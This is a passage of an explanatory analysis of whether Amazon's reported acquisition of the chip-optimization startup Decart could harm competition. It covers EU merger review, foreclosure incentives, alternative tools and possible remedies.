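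The route through Italy is also in dispute. Nvidia sued the Commission in January 2025, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Action brought on 10 January 2025* (2025). Nvidia had already won approval, but it contests the Commission's review itself. The EU's General Court held a hearing in March 2026, according to MLex's *Nvidia fighting EU Commission review of Run:ai deal at court this week* (2026), and no judgment has been reported since. If Nvidia wins, the Commission may find it harder to review a purchase of a company with sales as low as Decart's.

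### Could Amazon withhold DOS from other chips?

If Amazon owns DOS outright, it can decide which chips the software supports. Engineers have to retune models for each new chip, so Amazon could leave the current software in place but not adapt it to the next Nvidia GPU or Google TPU. Customers might never know how much faster the new chip could have been. According to Chambers' *Draft Merger Guidelines Out*, the EU's draft merger guidelines of April 2026 cover this kind of harm as "dynamic foreclosure", in which a company degrades rivals' access to future innovation.

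Support could also get worse without Amazon intending it. To have software ready when a chip goes on sale, engineers need confidential details from the chipmaker months earlier. Google has less reason to give those details to Amazon than to an independent startup. Customers might be just as reluctant to show Amazon how they built their models.

But control of DOS gives Amazon power over rivals only if enough of their customers depend on it. Decart hasn't published a customer list, and its sales are reportedly low. On that evidence, Decart looks more like Run:ai than an essential supplier to Nvidia or Google.

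### Would withholding it pay?

Suppose ten customers each spend $100 million a year on computing with other companies' chips, and each pays $2 million a year for DOS. If Amazon ends support for those chips, it loses $20 million a year in fees. If one customer then moves all its work to Trainium, and Amazon makes a 30% profit on that spending, Amazon gains $30 million a year. Ending support is therefore profitable if more than about 7% of the customers' total spending moves to Trainium.

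This changes if the customer was already renting Nvidia GPUs from Amazon, which offers them in its cloud alongside Trainium. If Amazon was making a 20% profit on those GPUs, the move to Trainium adds only $10 million, which is less than the lost fees. Without DOS, the Nvidia servers in Amazon's own data centers would also become less attractive.

Amazon would do better to keep supporting Nvidia GPUs in its own cloud and stop supporting them in other companies' clouds. It would still lose some fees, but it wouldn't damage its own GPU business. That would harm competition in chips and also in cloud computing, where Amazon is strong. Keegan's *Amazon rolls out updated Trainium chip, new AI models at re:Invent conference* describes its cloud lead as substantial, and the UK's competition authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud services.

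Google's TPUs are the most likely to lose support, because Amazon doesn't rent them out and would gain nothing from making them faster. Amazon has put Peter DeSantis in charge of both its chips and its most ambitious AI models, so he has good reason to assign Decart's engineers to that work first. Nothing suggests that Amazon plans to cut anyone off, but it could neglect other chips by keeping the engineers busy on its own projects.

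### What customers could use instead

Many tools help developers run models on different chips, and most of the general ones are open source.

| Tool | Who owns or runs it | Main use | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRT | Nvidia | Speeding up finished models | Nvidia |
| ROCm | AMD | Programming AMD's GPUs | AMD |
| Neuron | Amazon | Compiling and tuning models | Trainium, Inferentia |
| XLA | Open-source project begun by Google | Compiling models | TPUs, GPUs and others |
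| PyTorch | Foundation; begun by Meta | Building and running models | Most major AI chips |
| Triton | Open-source project begun by OpenAI | Writing kernels | Mainly Nvidia and AMD |
| vLLM | Open-source project in the PyTorch Foundation | Serving language models | Nvidia, AMD, TPUs, Trainium and others |
| MAX | Modular, a startup | Running and tuning models | Nvidia, AMD and others |

These tools aren't exact substitutes for DOS. PyTorch, for example, lets a developer describe a model once and run it on several chips, but the model may run slowly on some of them. Chiang, in *Think in Context*, lists native PyTorch support among the features that Amazon presented with Trainium3, so developers can now move to Trainium with fewer changes to their code. They may still have to tune the kernels, which is the work Decart sells DOS for.

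Decart says that DOS shortens the work from months to a few weeks (Faisal, 2026, *Amazon Buys Decart's AI Chip Optimization Tech in $7.5 Billion Deal*). If so, losing DOS would mainly delay a customer. A company that spends $10 million a month on computing, and could save 20% by changing chips, would miss $6 million in savings if the change took three months longer. That is a real cost, but it wouldn't necessarily stop the company from changing chips.

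The customers with the most to lose are companies that run their own large models but have no team to optimize them. The largest AI labs employ their own kernel engineers, and many small companies rent finished models and never tune software for a chip. An authority would want to know how many companies between these two groups use DOS and what they would do without it.

AI is also making this work easier to replace. AccelOpt, which Amazon (2026) lists among its papers for the machine learning systems conference MLSys, uses AI agents that rewrite kernels and learn from earlier attempts. It raised the average performance of a set of test kernels for Trainium2 from 45% to 59% of the chip's peak. Google or Nvidia could use similar agents to tune models for their own chips. If such systems keep improving, competitors could replace much of what DOS does within a few years, which would leave Amazon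 little power to foreclose anyone.

### The case that the deal helps competition

The best argument for the deal is Nvidia's strength. *Run.ai software will be made open source in wake of Nvidia acquisition* (Kobie) reports that Nvidia had about 80% of the market for AI GPUs when it bought Run:ai. Part of its advantage is the large amount of software that developers have already written and tuned for its chips. *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in July that the French competition authority's investigation of Nvidia was almost complete.

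Suppose a customer pays Nvidia $100 for a certain amount of computing. Trainium would do the same work for $70, but moving to it would cost the customer another $40. Nvidia can keep charging $100 because moving would bring the customer's total to $110. If DOS reduces the cost of moving to $10, that total falls to $80, and Nvidia has to lower its price to about $80 to keep the customer. The customer then saves about $20 even if it never uses Trainium.

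By Amazon's own account, Anthropic and several other customers have cut their costs for training and running models by up to 50% with Trainium. "Up to" can cover much smaller savings, but Anthropic's use of the chips lends the claim some support, because Anthropic is a demanding customer that could buy chips elsewhere.

Amazon might also make DOS cheaper. An independent Decart has to profit from the software, while Amazon earns money whenever a customer rents Trainium, so it could include DOS at no extra charge to attract more customers. Economists call this the elimination of double markups, because one company replaces two that each added a profit margin.

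The draft EU guidelines would give such arguments more prominence. De Brauw's *Europe’s new draft merger guidelines* (2026) explains that a "theory of benefit" would be part of the assessment from the start, alongside the theory of harm. Houthoff distinguishes direct benefits, such as lower costs, from dynamic ones, such as a greater ability or incentive to innovate. Amazon could claim both kinds but would have to prove them.

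Amazon would also have to show that it needs the acquisition to get these benefits. That may be difficult, because Decart has been tuning models for Trainium as an independent company since 2025. By December 2025 it had become one of Amazon's largest AI customers, according to CTech's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*. Amazon could reply that a supplier with other customers would never put its whole team on Trainium. That is probably true, but other chips would lose Decart's support if the whole team worked on Trainium.

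An independent DOS can weaken Nvidia too. Dina (2026) says in *Amazon in talks to buy Decart for about $7bn, WSJ reports* that Decart makes it easier for developers to move between chips, which would help customers leave Nvidia for Google as well as Amazon. It would also help them leave Amazon. Under Amazon's ownership, DOS would probably still bring customers to Trainium, but Amazon would have little reason to help them move away.

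On the public evidence, the benefit to Trainium looks larger than the loss to other chips. Nvidia's market share is well established, but nobody has shown that many Nvidia or Google customers depend on DOS. Amazon's position as a challenger makes the benefit seem more certain than it is, though, because a contract with Decart might provide much of it without a purchase.

Amazon's position in each market also matters because of a recent judgment. On 9 September 2026, the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to block the travel company Booking from buying eTraveli, a flight agency. *Keeping a market where it is can now be the harm* (Schrepel, 2026) explains that even a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point in market share can be enough to block a deal if it helps preserve a dominant company's position. Booking had 60% to 70% of its market. An opponent of the Decart deal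 could apply this reasoning to cloud computing, but Amazon's share there is much lower. The judgment would threaten Nvidia more if it tried to buy Decart.

### Nvidia's stake and the lack of public objections

Nvidia reportedly tried to buy Decart, and it has owned shares in the company since May. The investors in that month's funding round together bought roughly 7.5% of Decart. Another firm led the round, so Nvidia probably bought no more than a few percent. Each 1% would bring it about $75 million at the reported price, so its total payout would be too small to influence how a company of its size sees a competitor's purchase.

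The investment could still affect what Nvidia says in public. Investors often agree in advance to support a sale that most shareholders approve, and Nvidia may have done so, which would make its silence weak evidence that it is unconcerned. If Nvidia did complain, that would be a reason to stop the deal only if it were worried about losing access to DOS, and not just about facing a better Trainium.

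By early December 2026, no competitor, customer or official was known to have publicly objected to the Decart deal. The deal was less than two weeks old, and companies usually give authorities their views in private. In the Run:ai case, civil society groups sent their joint submission on 10 December 2024, ten days before the Commission's decision.

### The loss of an independent supplier

Chipmakers have bought several independent companies that did similar work. Hayden (2024), in *NVIDIA Continues AI Software Build-out with Two More Acquisitions*, reported that Nvidia was buying both Run:ai and Deci, which makes AI models more efficient. Nvidia later bought OctoAI and CentML, and AMD bought Nod.ai and Brium. All four worked on running models faster. An authority that examines each deal separately may conclude each time that enough independent suppliers remain, until very few are left. Modular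 was still independent in September 2025, when it raised $250 million.

An independent supplier can recommend whichever chip is cheapest for a customer, while Amazon would have a reason to recommend Trainium. Decart was not entirely neutral, since Amazon was its partner and Nvidia its investor, but it earned money from DOS whichever chip the customer chose. The open-source projects in the table replace some of what customers would lose. But chipmakers and AI developers pay many of the engineers who work on them, and nobody is obliged to tune a model for a particular customer.

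The deal probably has little effect on engineers' pay and choice of jobs. An authority might look at the Israeli job market separately, since most of Decart's staff work in Israel and its founders refused Anthropic's demand to move people to San Francisco. But Nvidia, Google, Apple, Intel and Microsoft have large engineering centers there, so Decart's engineers would have other employers to choose from. The founders' five-year commitments and their reported promise not to compete affect only three people, although they are the most likely to start a company to replace Decart.

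### Remedies

If an authority found a problem, it could approve the deal with conditions suited to the harm instead of trying to block it.

| Harm | Possible condition | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| DOS gets worse on other chips | Amazon supports them for a fixed number of years, to the same standard as Trainium | Quality is hard to measure |
| Existing customers lose DOS | Amazon extends their contracts and lets them keep and modify the code | They may lack the engineers to maintain it |
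| Amazon learns rivals' secrets | A separate team handles their chips and models | The team still works for Amazon |
| The market loses an independent supplier | Amazon licenses or sells the code for other chips to another company, with some of the engineers | The engineers may not want to move |
| The founders can't start a competitor | Amazon shortens their promise not to compete | They may stay for the money anyway |

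The Commission used the first and third of these in 2023, when the chipmaker Broadcom bought VMware, whose software lets one server do the work of many. It was concerned that Broadcom would make VMware's software work badly with components from a competitor, Marvell. Broadcom promised that for ten years it would give Marvell the same technical access as its own staff and keep the team that handled Marvell's confidential information separate.

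A similar promise would be harder to enforce for DOS. Broadcom had to keep two products working together in a known way, and Marvell could test whether they did. Amazon would have to keep making other companies' chips faster, and nobody knows in advance how fast a model can run on a new chip. An authority could require Amazon to release each update for all supported chips on the same day, or to assign a minimum number of engineers to Nvidia's and Google's chips. Those terms would be easier to check, but Amazon could meet both without its engineers doing their best work.

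If the code were open source, Amazon couldn't withdraw the existing version. Run:ai announced that it would open-source its software after joining Nvidia, to extend it beyond Nvidia's GPUs, according to heise online's *Nvidia acquires AI software company Run:ai and plans to disclose the software*. The Commission didn't require this. In April 2025 Nvidia open-sourced Run:ai's scheduler, the part that assigns jobs to chips, but kept selling the full platform. An authority that wanted all of DOS to become open source would have to make that a condition and list the parts to be released. Even then, other companies would need engineers who could adapt the code to new chips, and Amazon would have hired the people who know it best.

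Conditions can also reduce the benefits of the deal. If Amazon had to assign a third of Decart's engineers to competing chips, it would have fewer people to improve Trainium, and Nvidia might face weaker competition. A condition that protected existing customers for two or three years would reduce the benefits much less. It would give those customers time to choose another tool, and competitors time to build one, without requiring Amazon to improve Google's chips indefinitely.
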